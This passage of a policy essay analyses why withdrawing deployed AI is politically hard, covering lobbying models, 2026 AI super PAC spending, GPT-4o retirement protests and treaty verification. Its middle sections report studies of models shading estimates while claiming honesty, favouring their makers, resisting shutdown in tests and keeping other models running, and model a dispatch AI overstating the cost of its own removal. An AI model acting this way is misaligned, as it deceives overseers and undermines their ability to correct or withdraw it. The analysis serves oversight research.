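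Suppose the dispatch AI carries a danger of 28 units and withdrawing it would cause a loss of 18, so withdrawal is worth 10 to the public as a whole. If *a* is 0.5, the government values that gain at 5, and an offer of more than 5 will persuade it to leave the AI in place. If one unit is $100 million, withdrawal would cost the three companies 6 units together, so they would be better off paying slightly more than 5 to prevent it. The public would then forgo the gain of 10.

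The households would gain 16. If they could organise as well as the companies do, they could win by offering just over 1, because the government already counts 5 in favour of withdrawal and the companies can't profitably offer more than 6. In this model the withdrawal fails only because the households have no lobby, which is the situation Olson explained.

### How AI use pays for its own defence

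As people come to depend on AI, withdrawal causes a larger loss, and organised beneficiaries bear part of it. In the table, their share is always a third, as in the example, while the danger stays at 28 and the weight at 0.5.

| Loss from withdrawal | Value of withdrawal to the public | Offer needed to prevent it | Most that beneficiaries would offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 16 | 8 | 4 |
| 18 | 10 | 5 | 6 |
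| 24 | 4 | 2 | 8 |

Dependence on AI labor makes the government cheaper to persuade and gives the beneficiaries more reason to pay. Lobbying starts to block withdrawal when the loss from withdrawing exceeds 16.8, whereas a single decision-maker facing no lobbyists would withdraw at any loss below 28. A developer that expects this much support in a few years has less reason to fear the threat of withdrawal.

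The one-third share is invented, but the direction of the effect doesn't depend on it. Each bank or hospital that adopts AI becomes another employer that would lose from a withdrawal, often in a constituency where no AI company has an office. The people who used to do the work retire or find other jobs, so fewer are left who might campaign to get it back. AI companies also have more to spend on lobbying as they sell more. In February 2026 Anthropic was taking in roughly $75 million every two days.

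### What the model leaves out

The weight of 0.5 makes lobbies look strong. In 1999, Pinelopi Goldberg and Giovanni Maggi fitted the model to American trade barriers and estimated that the government put more than 50 times as much weight on a dollar of public welfare as on a dollar of contributions. With a weight of 50, stopping a withdrawal worth 10 would take an offer above 500, and no lobby would pay that to avoid losing 6. Contributions would matter only when withdrawal was barely worthwhile. Trade barriers may be a poor guide to decisions about AI, but the estimate is a reason not to assume that any well-funded lobby will win.

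The model also treats contributions as something officials value for their own sake. American politicians mostly want money for campaigns, so a contribution's value to them depends on whether it wins votes. A contribution from an unpopular industry may lose more votes than it wins.

Lobbyists also supply information, which is left out of the model, in which the government already knows what withdrawal would do. A minister would hear mostly from those who bear the burden of removing the AI, as with Claude at the Pentagon. A hospital or its AI supplier could defeat a withdrawal by exaggerating the harm, without contributing anything.

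A lobby can also threaten to spend against officials who oppose it. If the threat works, the official gives way and the lobby spends nothing, so its spending records will understate its influence.

### Two networks in the 2026 midterms

Most of the AI money in the US congressional elections of November 2026 came through two networks of super PACs, committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, which launched in August 2025, wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that would override state laws. Public First, which wants stricter rules, launched a few months later to oppose it.

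Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who run a venture capital firm that invests in AI, each gave $25 million to the Leading the Future network. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna together gave another $25 million, according to Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a page compiled from official filings. The network's lead committee had raised $75.5 million by the end of March, according to Transformer's *Leading the Future*. These four people had therefore supplied about 99 per cent of the total, an extreme case of the small groups that Olson thought could act easily.

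Public First is harder to explain with Olson's theory, because it raised large sums to protect people who mostly gave it nothing. By the end of June, its organisers said that its parent nonprofit, Public First Action, had raised $80 million, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Some donors gave because they believed in the cause. Amodei gave its super PACs $1 million and other Anthropic employees gave more than $2 million, according to Citation Needed's *Public First*. But Public First, the best-funded campaign to protect the public from AI, relied heavily on Anthropic, a company that sells AI. Anthropic was the largest known donor, giving $20 million in February and another $20 million in July.

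| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Total spending as reported | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own count |
| Spending for or against federal candidates, from filings | About $37 million | About $26 million |
| Candidates for Congress backed | 48 | 17 |
| Elected | 41, with two races undecided at the time of the count | 10 |

The reported totals and the results come from NDTV Profit. The totals are much higher than the amounts in the filings, mainly because the two sets of figures cover different things.

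Leading the Future announced in the spring that it had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026), but the filings show only about $75 million. The larger figure apparently included promises. Brockman, for example, dropped a planned second gift of $25 million after OpenAI's employees objected. Stan's *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026) reports that the network ended the campaign with just over $20 million. It therefore spent about $55 million, close to the $54 million in the table. The $37 million covers only advertising and mail for or against candidates for Congress. The rest probably paid for state races, overheads and general campaigning about AI.

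For Public First, Transformer's *Jobs and Democracy PAC* and *Defending Our Values PAC* list $18.5 million and $7.9 million of spending on federal candidates, about $26 million together. The other $37 million is close to the $40 million that Anthropic gave, which Public First Action could use to educate the public about AI policy but not to influence elections. That restriction may explain why the $37 million isn't listed as candidate spending, though the nonprofit's accounts would have to confirm it. The line between educating the public and influencing elections is also unclear. Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* describes an advertisement saying that New Jersey "needs leaders like" a named congressman, which may count as education because it didn't tell viewers how to vote.

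### The fight over Alex Bores

The networks' biggest contest was the June Democratic primary for Congress in New York's 12th district. One candidate, Alex Bores, had co-written the RAISE Act, New York's AI safety law. Leading the Future spent $8.2 million against him. Public First spent $13.2 million of the nearly $19 million that groups spent supporting him, according to Arizona Capitol Times (2026). Bores came a close second.

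It is unclear whether Leading the Future caused his defeat. He had more than twice as much AI money behind him as against him, and the attacks made him better known. One commentator quoted in Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) inferred from the network's failure to celebrate that it knew it wasn't responsible. The winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so the $8.2 million didn't result in a friendlier representative.

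The network's spending may still have made lawmakers elsewhere more cautious. In the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*, Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, an industry critic, said that the network wanted to intimidate lawmakers into staying away from AI safety altogether. If a state legislator saw what happened to Bores and quietly dropped a bill, that decision would not appear in any spending record.

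Both networks drew back after the primaries. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found from filings and independent race ratings that they had spent $50.7 million on primaries, but that by late October only 5 per cent of their direct spending had gone to contested general elections. Critics told Sledge that the industry had noticed how unpopular it was. Leading the Future said instead that money does more in primaries, where it can make candidates known and shape their views on AI (UA.News, *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*). Both explanations could be true, since an unpopular backer does a candidate less harm in a race that few people follow.

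The main exception was South Carolina, where committees linked to Leading the Future put about $5 million behind the Republican senator Darline Graham in the last weeks of the campaign. Her Democratic opponent called her "Data Center Darline" and won, in a state that Trump had carried by 18 points. But Democrats gained across the country, so Graham might have lost even without the industry's help.

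### Why win rates mislead

Leading the Future's candidates won 85 per cent of the time and Public First's won 59 per cent, but this difference doesn't show that Leading the Future had more influence. A group that backed 40 certain winners and won only one of eight close races would also win 41 of 48, or 85 per cent. Leading the Future put much of its general election money into safe seats, and most of the candidates it backed in close races lost.

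The cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, Fairshake, is a clearer case because *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) separates the PAC's races by how close they were. Fairshake claimed a success rate of about 92 per cent. Its candidates won all 74 races in which they were clear or likely favourites, but only 10 of the 18 competitive races.

Even the figure for close races is a poor measure of influence. A group could back eight candidates who each had an even chance of winning anyway, see four of them win, and have changed nothing. Its influence depends on how many would have won without the money and how differently the winners then behave. Money spent on a safe seat can still buy gratitude or a meeting, but it doesn't always. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on advertising for Byron Donalds, Florida's next governor, who then came out in favour of state AI rules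 that its donors oppose.

### From regulation to withdrawal

The two networks disagreed about rules for AI that would remain in use, and neither campaigned over withdrawing it. Both accept some safeguards and mainly disagree about whether federal law should override state law, according to an article published by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu. So the midterms can't show how either would react if a government ordered AI out of banks or power stations.

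A handful of people committed $75 million within months to influence rules that might raise their costs. A withdrawal of AI labor would end some of their revenue, so they would have reason to spend more. Businesses that use AI played little part in the fight over those rules, but a withdrawal would give them a reason to join in.

After the midterms, Leading the Future's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, noted that AI regulation needs 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate. If withdrawal required a new law, beneficiaries could therefore block it with 41 senators, even after losing most of the elections they had paid for. If the president already had the power to order withdrawal, as with Claude and Fable 5, the same threshold would make the order hard to overturn by law. Beneficiaries would then have to win over the president or go to court, as Anthropic did in 2026 when it bargained over Fable and sued over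 Claude.

### What GPT-4o's users could and couldn't do

Users without a super PAC have also resisted losing an AI system. On 7 August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed its older models from ChatGPT, including GPT-4o, which many people liked for its warmth. Some had used it as a companion or confidant and described losing it as losing a friend. Users protested on Reddit and other sites, and some cancelled their subscriptions. Within about a day OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that paying customers could have GPT-4o back. He later promised plenty of notice before any future removal.

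These users were scattered around the world and unorganised, so one would expect very little from them based on Olson's argument. But complaining online takes a few minutes, and each of them had lost something they cared about. OpenAI could also give way easily, because it still had the model and the people who wanted it were offering to pay.

On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. Users protested again, and more than 20,000 signed a petition, but this time the company went ahead. It said that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose the model each day, which could mean hundreds of thousands of people. By then families had brought lawsuits claiming that GPT-4o had encouraged relatives to harm themselves, so keeping it had become riskier for the company.

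Attached users could thus get a sudden decision reversed, and they probably delayed the final one by six months, but they couldn't keep the model available once most customers had moved on. Six months could be a long time if a dangerous system were still running. In both cases, though, a company that could lose those users' subscriptions made the decision. A government acting on a danger has less reason to listen to a small group of customers, especially if many of them live abroad.

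ChatGPT's users also still had newer AI, so the change replaced a model rather than withdrawing AI, which may be why the second removal succeeded. If a government took away every AI companion at once, users would have no newer one to get used to, and their protest might grow over six months instead of fading. The companions might also encourage the protest.

### When beneficiaries disagree

Beneficiaries often aren't allies, contrary to the assumption so far. When the Pentagon ordered Claude's removal, OpenAI announced its own deal with the military within hours. Suppose replacing one supplier's AI is worth 10 to the public, which the government values at 5, and would cost the supplier 6. A competitor that expects to gain 4 from replacing it can offer the government up to 4 for the change. The threatened supplier would then have to offer more than 9 to keep its place, although it would lose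 only 6 by being replaced.

Rivalry between AI companies helps a government that wants to change suppliers, but not one that wants to withdraw AI labor. If no AI may do the work, the current supplier's competitor cannot win the business and may lose its own, so both companies have reason to oppose the order together. A government that has found the industry divided over changing suppliers should therefore expect much more resistance to a withdrawal.

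AI companies also lobby on both sides of the safety debate. In explaining its second donation to Public First Action, Anthropic (2026) said that governments should ultimately be able to "slow or block the deployment" of models that pose a serious risk of catastrophe. Citation Needed notes that critics suggest Anthropic also wants rules that would help its business. Blocking a new model leaves existing AI at work, and Anthropic has not asked anyone to give up AI labor. Its support for this power would be most useful to a government that wanted to keep a dangerous model from becoming indispensable.

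People whose jobs AI has taken or may take would be more natural allies for withdrawal. They are easier to organise than households because each has a lot to lose and many already belong to a union. American dockworkers went on strike for three days in October 2024 and won a contract that limits automation at ports. Dispatchers might do something similar while they still worked alongside the AI. Once they had retired and nobody had replaced them, the union would have no members left to strike, so this support for withdrawal disappears as dependence on AI grows.

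The election is the best evidence against the power of AI lobbies. On the day Graham lost, voters rejected data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures, according to Stan. Altman had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, said in a syndicated story carried by NDTV Profit that members of Congress would fear being on the wrong side of voters much more than they feared the industry's spending. In Utah, Doug Fiefia won a state senate seat after resisting White House pressure to drop an AI bill and attacking AI super PACs during his campaign, Axios reports. In terms of the Grossman-Helpman model, some contributions may have come to have negative value for the politicians who received them.

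In 2026, voters could reject the AI industry without giving anything up. But if AI labor were withdrawn from a critical function at a bank, customers waiting for their wages would already be calling their representatives, so the bank's AI supplier might need few advertisements to build political pressure.

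## When AI systems influence the decision to withdraw them

While the Pentagon was working out how to remove Claude, some of its staff were still using Claude for research and intelligence. An official who relies on an AI this way might well ask it what would happen if the government stopped using it.

AI could weaken a threat to withdraw it in three ways. It could influence the officials it advises, it could persuade the public or legislators to oppose the withdrawal, or a company could use it to argue the company's own case, for instance by having it write to every member of a legislature. In the third case, the AI is a tool serving the company's interest, as an advertising agency would be. The AI could be acting on an interest of its own only in the first two cases.

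Each route weakens the threat only under certain conditions.

| | AI advises officials | AI persuades the public or legislators | A company argues its case with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Officials ask the AI, or rely on figures it produces | People discuss the withdrawal with it or read what it writes | The company can reach officials or voters |
| Skill | A plausible estimate is enough | It must change minds for long enough to affect the decision | It must do better than the people the company would otherwise hire |
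| Stake in continued use | The AI favours its own continued use, though a bias without any motive does the same harm | The AI favours its own continued use | The company has the stake, and the AI needs none |
| No independent advice | Nobody else can estimate the loss from withdrawal | People don't hear an equally persuasive case for withdrawal | The company's opponents have no comparable AI |

Advising officials takes an AI system the least skill, because it only has to give them a number they can't check, whereas persuasion requires changing many people's minds.

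### When the AI estimates the cost of its own removal

Suppose an agency can order an AI off the power grid. In the United States, the proposed Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down an AI model, according to an article published by the Office of Rep. Lieu.

The misbehaving dispatch AI again poses a danger of 28 units. Its withdrawal would cause a loss of 20, so the agency would be 8 units better off withdrawing it. But the agency doesn't know the loss would be 20. It asks the dispatch AI, which has the best data on how the grid would run without it, and the AI answers 30. Because 30 is more than 28, the agency leaves the AI in place, which is the wrong decision even though the procedure was sensible.

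The AI has to exaggerate the loss by more than 40 per cent to get this result. If the true loss were 26, exaggerating by 8 per cent would be enough. If the agency relied on the AI for both figures, the AI could reverse the decision by overstating the loss and understating the danger by 17 per cent each.

An agency that suspects the AI's estimate is biased can ignore it. Suppose the agency considers losses of 20 and 30 equally likely before asking, and knows the AI will answer 30 either way. The average loss is 25, so the agency withdraws the AI. It gains 8 if the loss is 20 and loses 2 if the loss is 30, for an average gain of 3. If it had believed the AI, it would have kept the AI in use and gained nothing. An accurate independent estimate would raise the average gain to 4, because the agency would then withdraw the AI only when the loss was 20.

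Independent estimates become harder to get once the human dispatchers have retired. The agency may then have to rely on the AI's own records, or on engineers who have never run the grid by hand.

### Evidence that models shade their advice

The closest evidence comes from tests of advice on other subjects. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models for estimates that are hard to check, such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. The user added that a donation would go to a good or a bad cause, depending on whether the estimate was above a set threshold. Most models' estimates shifted towards the side of the threshold that helped the good cause.

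In one case, the good cause would benefit if the answer was below 40 million. Claude Opus 4.6 first calculated 54 million, then revised its assumptions several times and settled on 36 million, while repeatedly claiming that its estimate was honest. Qwen models, from the Chinese company Alibaba, more often admitted that they were trying to help the good cause. An official reading Claude's reasoning would have seen that Claude mentioned the threshold but claimed it made no difference.

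Some models also favoured the company that made them. When a user considering investing in an AI company asked how likely the AI bubble was to burst, Claude models gave a lower probability if the company was Anthropic. OpenAI's GPT models showed no such bias, and Google's Gemini was slightly biased against Google.

An adviser can also mislead without giving any figures. In another test, a user with a job offer asked for research on how much interesting work matters. When the offer came from Anthropic, 50 per cent of the answers from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 cited a paper on how employees can make a dull job more interesting. When the user was thinking of leaving Anthropic, 15 per cent did. The dispatch AI could similarly give the agency accurate studies, but only ones about blackouts under human control.

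Betley and colleagues warn that a model's bias towards AI from its own company would undermine its use in safety evaluations. They add that the biases they found were often small and that they didn't test high-stakes decisions. They also developed most of their tests on Claude, which probably makes Claude look worse than its competitors.

Models may favour AI in general as well as their own makers. In *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026) asked 11 models to estimate salaries for about 2,000 real jobs. The models overestimated pay by 11.0 per cent for AI jobs and 3.5 per cent for closely matched jobs outside AI. Changing only the job title to an AI-related one raised the estimate by about 10 per cent. A bias of that size would reverse the agency's decision only if the true loss from withdrawal was above about 25.5, so it matters only when the decision is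 close.

An agency might also ask an AI how serious the misbehaviour was. Finke and Casper (2026), in *Corporate Loyalty*, asked 21 models from seven companies about 206 news stories that reflected badly on those companies. They scored each company's models on a scale where 0 means treating all the companies alike and 1 means always favouring their own maker and condemning the others. xAI's models scored 0.15, DeepSeek's 0.08, Anthropic's 0.05 and OpenAI's 0.04. Google's, Meta's and Alibaba's showed no clear bias. At each of the four companies whose models showed bias, the newest model was the least biased. That may be progress, but newer models may also be better at recognising a test.

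### How persuasive AI is

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence on persuasion. It reports four preregistered experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a person, and rated it again. The researchers did not tell them which they were talking to. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

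The human persuaders ranged from ordinary people to world champion debaters. The best of them could win cash prizes of up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Points by which they shifted opinion, compared with the control group | Further points by which AI beat them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people chosen at random | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| The best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
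| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. Its messages averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters' messages averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and did no better than the coached debaters. Participants mostly could not tell which claims were false, and false claims were about as closely associated with persuasion as true ones. This is worrying for a debate about withdrawal, because an AI could produce dozens of technical claims about the grid faster than engineers could check them.

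The fourth experiment tested behaviour. Participants could give some or all of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity. Compared with the control group, the AI raised donations by an average of 21.3 pence and the canvassers by 6.6 pence.

When Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and they could no longer detect the human persuaders' effect. They also found no detectable effect on a new donation after about four and a half months. A single conversation could therefore influence a decision about withdrawal that a government had to make within weeks, but would have little effect on an election a year away. An AI that people use every day might renew the effect, though nobody has tested whether repeated conversations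 do so.

Experiments before real elections produced similar or smaller shifts. Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025) reports that chatbots moved Donald Trump's supporters almost 4 points towards Kamala Harris in the United States, and moved opposition supporters by up to 10 points in Canada and Poland. About one in ten participants in Canada and Poland changed how they said they would vote, as did one in 25 in the United States.

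### From experiments to politics

In November 2026, Karthik Tadepalli surveyed this research in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* and found no evidence that AI was persuading people on a large scale outside experiments. Felix Simon, an Oxford researcher who studies AI's effects on society, had suggested in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* (2026) that real-world influence may be harder to achieve than persuasion in a study.

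One reason may be that researchers paid people to spend about 14 minutes discussing a policy, and few voters would do that with a stranger's chatbot. A popular assistant or companion already has its users' attention, so it would have less difficulty getting them to listen to it about its own removal.

Legislators are harder to influence than the people in these experiments because they have staff, hear from competing lobbyists and often follow a party position. But they may still use AI to summarise a bill or draft questions for a hearing, and the AI's bias then affects them as bad advice would, even without a persuasive conversation.

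AI mainly makes it easier for a company to argue its own case. Companies already lobby to protect their products, and AI could let them send a tailored reply to every worried customer. Households too scattered to organise a campaign for withdrawal could also have an AI write one. But Hackenburg and colleagues point out that AI suppliers can decide which positions their models will argue for. A campaign to withdraw AI might therefore depend on the goodwill of the companies it opposes.

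A limited search found no documented case of an AI system lobbying on its own behalf to stay in use. The lobbying in public records is by companies. In the first quarter of 2026, during its dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic lobbied lawmakers on defence procurement and supply chain risk, according to Axios' *AI+ Government*.

### Whether an AI has anything to lose

The lack of such cases fits the objection that AI systems have no stake in being kept, but there is some evidence against that objection. Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* acknowledges that in tests, some models have taken harmful actions to avoid being shut down or replaced when they had no other recourse.

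Models also have fairly stable preferences about their work. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) describes tests in which 20 models had to choose between tasks and then do their choice. The models avoided tedious work, and more capable models had stronger and more coherent preferences. Training objectives did not explain many of these preferences.

A model that prefers some tasks to others won't necessarily act on that preference, though. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) offered models outcomes that the models had said they strongly preferred. The models' work was no better than when they were offered nothing. If a promised reward doesn't make a model work harder, the prospect of removal may not make it slant its advice.

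It is also unclear whose preferences these are. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) argues that they may belong to the persona a model adopts rather than to the model itself. Similarly, Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025), in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, found that GPT-4o linked its own name with positive words and its competitors' names with negative ones, but favoured Gemini when told that it was Gemini. When the researchers didn't tell it which model it was, the preference vanished. A preference that one line of instructions can shift to a competitor is a weak basis for a long campaign to stay in use.

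A government can't usefully threaten an AI directly unless the AI has a stake in the outcome, but that stake also gives the AI a reason to mislead the officials who would carry out the threat.

A related objection is that current biases may reflect only the developers' interests. Finke and Casper consider three explanations for the favouritism they measured. A company might have intended it, produced it by accident (for example, by training a model on its employees' writing), or built a model that developed the goal of protecting its maker. Their results can't distinguish between these explanations. Anthropic tells Claude in its published guidance to be cautious about actions that would harm the company's reputation, so intentional favouritism is at least plausible in Claude's case.

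Trabelsi and colleagues found inflated figures but did not show a motive. The reason for the inflation doesn't matter to an agency that has already acted on a bad estimate, but it does affect the remedy. A government can fine a company that deliberately trains its model to exaggerate. If the company doesn't know about the bias, someone has to find it before the company can fix it.

### Asking a model about its own retirement

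Anthropic formally asks its models about their own removal. In November 2025 it promised to interview each model it retires and record any preferences the model expresses about the development and use of future models, though it didn't commit to acting on them. It also promised to keep the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists.

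In a trial interview, Claude Sonnet 3.6 was "generally neutral" about its retirement and did not ask to stay in service. It asked Anthropic to standardise the interviews and give more support to users attached to particular models, and Anthropic did both.

Claude Opus 3, retired on 5 January 2026, was the first model to go through Anthropic's full retirement process. *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* reports that the model described itself as "at peace" with retirement and said it wanted somewhere to share its reflections. Anthropic gave it a blog, with staff reviewing each post. The company also kept the model available to paying users, mainly because many users and researchers found it especially compelling.

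These interviews let a model give its views but not decide whether it is withdrawn. Anthropic had already decided to replace both models with newer ones. It also concedes that the answers can depend on the context and on how much the model trusts the company. A calm answer or a plea to stay would therefore be weak evidence of whether a model has a stake in the decision.

Anthropic hopes gentler retirements will give models less reason to resist, but gentler retirements may also weaken the threat of withdrawal. In the example with ten grid operators, an AI stood to gain 40 by misbehaving and lose 100 if they all withdrew it. If knowing its weights would be preserved cut that loss to 30, the AI would misbehave even if it were certain the operators would withdraw it. This assumes the AI cares about being preserved, since an AI that only wanted to control the grid would gain nothing from being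 kept in storage.

### Second opinions from other AI

An agency that distrusts the dispatch AI could ask a competitor's AI instead. If AI systems care about their own survival, a rival might gain from the dispatch AI's removal and so have no reason to defend it. A model that only favours its own maker might also be more candid about another company's product.

Some evidence suggests that AI agents favour models from their own developer. Betley and colleagues gave agents sets of answers that all came from the same model but were labelled with different models' names. Anthropic's agent more often chose answers labelled as an older Claude model's over those labelled as GPT-4o's, and OpenAI's agent favoured the GPT-4o label in one of two sets. A strict instruction to read only the questions and answers removed these biases. An agency could similarly hide the supplier's name when it asks for an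 assessment, but it can't hide from the dispatch AI which system it is considering removing.

A competitor has its own bias and may understate how hard the change would be. It also has no business to win from a full withdrawal, so its advice is most useful when the agency wants to replace one AI with another. All 11 models that Trabelsi and colleagues tested were biased towards AI, so asking several of them might only produce several inflated estimates. Fortune (2026) reports on tests in which models acted to keep other models running, which is a reason not to rely on rivalry between them.

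### The same advice everywhere

The people who might correct a biased estimate may be using the same AI. Finke and Casper note that people's biases vary, whereas every copy of a model has the same biases. The agency, the utility, a hospital and a newspaper could each consult a different copy and take the copies' agreement as confirmation.

Suppose an agency asks five independent experts whether to withdraw the AI, and each has a 30 per cent chance of wrongly advising against it. The chance that most of them are wrong is 16 per cent, and the chance that all five are wrong is about one in 400. If five offices instead consult copies of one model that has the same error rate and always gives the same answer, both chances are 30 per cent. Real copies sometimes disagree, because their answers vary with the wording of the question and from one attempt to the next. But if they share a bias, asking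 more of them doesn't remove it.

Shared advice could also prevent countries from withdrawing together. In the assurance game between two neighbours, each government needed to be about 62 per cent confident that the other would withdraw before it would do so itself. Suppose the evidence justifies 70 per cent confidence, but both governments consult the same model and get an estimate of 60 per cent. Both then keep their AI, although both would have withdrawn if the estimate had been correct.

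## Agreements to withdraw together

Two governments that share a power grid may both want to withdraw together and still both keep their AI. If each would rather withdraw as long as the other does (an assurance game), trustworthy information about each other's plans can be enough to get both to withdraw. If each is better off keeping its AI whatever the other does (a prisoner's dilemma), someone also has to penalise those who keep AI or reward those who give it up.

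### Promises that depend on other promises

A conditional commitment is a promise to withdraw that binds only if named others also withdraw. Suppose the two governments can sign a treaty to remove AI from dispatch, and the treaty takes effect only once both have signed. If its neighbour signs, a government gets −12 by signing and −30 by refusing. If its neighbour refuses, the government gets −30 whether or not it signs. Signing can't leave it worse off, so it no longer needs to be 62 per cent sure that its neighbour will withdraw.

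This works at the signing stage even in the prisoner's dilemma. After signing, neither country in the assurance game gains by secretly keeping its AI, but in the prisoner's dilemma a country that does so gains 2 units, so the treaty needs policing. If the neighbour returns to AI when it detects cheating, putting both countries back at −30, a 10 per cent chance of detection is enough to cancel that gain.

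An agreement to withdraw together has to name its members. On a shared grid, the members should include every operator whose system could bring the grid down, but an operator that uses AI only to draft invoices can stay out.

The treaty also has to define what triggers withdrawal. If members judge for themselves, they may disagree when the evidence is unclear, and a strategically capable AI would try to cause such disagreement. The treaty could instead require withdrawal after any blackout that affects more than 100,000 homes and that a joint panel of engineers blames on the AI, so that all members act on one judgement. But companies would lobby the panel, and an AI that knew the threshold could limit its blackouts to 90,000 homes.

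Members also need to know when the treaty releases them. One option is to free everybody as soon as one member goes back to AI. This punishes the cheat, who loses the benefit of the others' withdrawal, but it also lets any member end the treaty. A fixed end date is risky in a prisoner's dilemma. In the final year there is no future cooperation to lose, so each country expects the others to cheat. Complying the year before then protects no future cooperation either, and the same reasoning can undo the treaty year by year back to its start. If the treaty renews automatically unless a member objects, it has no last year known in advance.

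### When one member can block everyone

The treaty also needs a threshold, the number of members who must join before it binds anyone. Among ten operators, a threshold of eight is far easier to reach than ten. But it lets two operators stay out, and they would enjoy a safer grid and win customers from the members. If every operator tries to be one of those two, the treaty fails. A threshold of ten removes this temptation, because the treaty binds no one if a single operator refuses.

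Requiring every operator to sign also gives each one a veto. If ten countries would each gain 18 units from joint withdrawal, one of them could demand up to 162 from the other nine in return for its signature. A developer that wanted to stop the treaty would need to win over only one government.

A few countries can delay or block a treaty that takes effect only after enough others ratify it. The Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases needed 55 countries to ratify it, including industrialised countries responsible for at least 55 per cent of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. When the United States, with about 36 per cent, refused to ratify in 2001, the others could not reach 55 per cent without Russia. Russia ratified only in late 2004, after the European Union had agreed to support its entry into the World Trade Organization. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 requires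 44 named countries to ratify it and has never entered into force. Most of its signatories have still gone decades without testing, so even a treaty without legal force may reassure countries that mainly need to know what the others intend.

### Checking that others have stopped

The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) describes verification as one party's ability to attest to what another has done. This can cover both how a country trains its AI and how it uses it.

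Compliance is hard to verify because it requires proving that something is not happening. A country can open one data centre to inspectors and still have another hidden elsewhere. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) lists this among the main challenges, along with a conflict between transparency and security. The access inspectors need to confirm compliance may also give them enough information to plan an attack.

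Most proposals focus on AI chips, which are easier to count than software. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers sending inspectors to count the chips in each data centre and install cameras to make sure none are removed. This could start immediately if countries granted access. Chips might later transmit their location.

### Plan A

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, published *AI 2040* (also called Plan A), a detailed scenario in which the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence. The two countries halt development in 2035, when AI matches the best human experts, and resume in 2040. The group presents the scenario as a recommendation rather than a prediction.

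Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) explains how two governments that expect each other to cheat could still sign an agreement. They would jointly control the supply of new chips, which is feasible because only a few companies design or make them. They would also trace existing chips through sales records and move them to data centres that both sides can audit. *Introducing Plan A* estimates that this would find 98.5 per cent of existing chips, and that a country would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage with the other 1.5 per cent. Inspectors therefore only have to find enough chips that neither country could win with the rest.

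The deal would not last forever. Astral Codex Ten points to New START, the nuclear arms treaty that Russia and the United States let expire in 2026, and to the Iran nuclear deal, which lasted barely two years. Chips and training methods also keep improving, and if a university's computers could one day train a dangerous model, almost anyone could hide a project.

People also have to interpret what the inspectors find. *What Plan A Cannot Verify* objects that somebody must decide whether a discrepancy in the chip count is an accounting error or a sign of a secret programme. A government that dreads returning to a race has a motive to accept that it is an accounting error.

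Plan A is a development pause, and it would greatly increase dependence on AI labor. During the pause, AI would become able to do most office work. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) likewise proposes to halt dangerous development while preserving access to current AI applications. Either agreement could succeed completely and still leave governments less able to withdraw AI from a power grid.

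### How growing computing power shortens the time to respond

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Li Gan (2026) asks how long a pause like Plan A's could hold. In Gan's model, the follower country is six months behind the leader. The follower initially gets 81 per cent of its progress by absorbing the leader's methods, and the rest from its own research. If the leader stopped alone, the follower would need 12 months to catch up, because it has less to absorb as the gap closes. If both countries agree to pause but the follower secretly continues, the leader therefore has 12 months to find out and respond.

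This response window shrinks during the pause. Neither country's AI improves, but their computing power keeps doubling every six months, so a secret programme that begins later has more chips and catches up sooner. After two years of honest compliance, the window is down to 5.7 months, although the visible gap hasn't changed.

Gan then asks whether the two countries would agree to a pause. Each gets a payoff of 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race. If one secretly advances while the other keeps waiting, the one that advances gets 3.2 and the other gets 0.6. Without monitoring, this is a prisoner's dilemma. If monitoring reveals a secret advance in time, the other country can restart its own programme, and both end up with 1.0. Its threat to restart is credible because it gets 1.0 by restarting and only 0.6 by continuing to wait.

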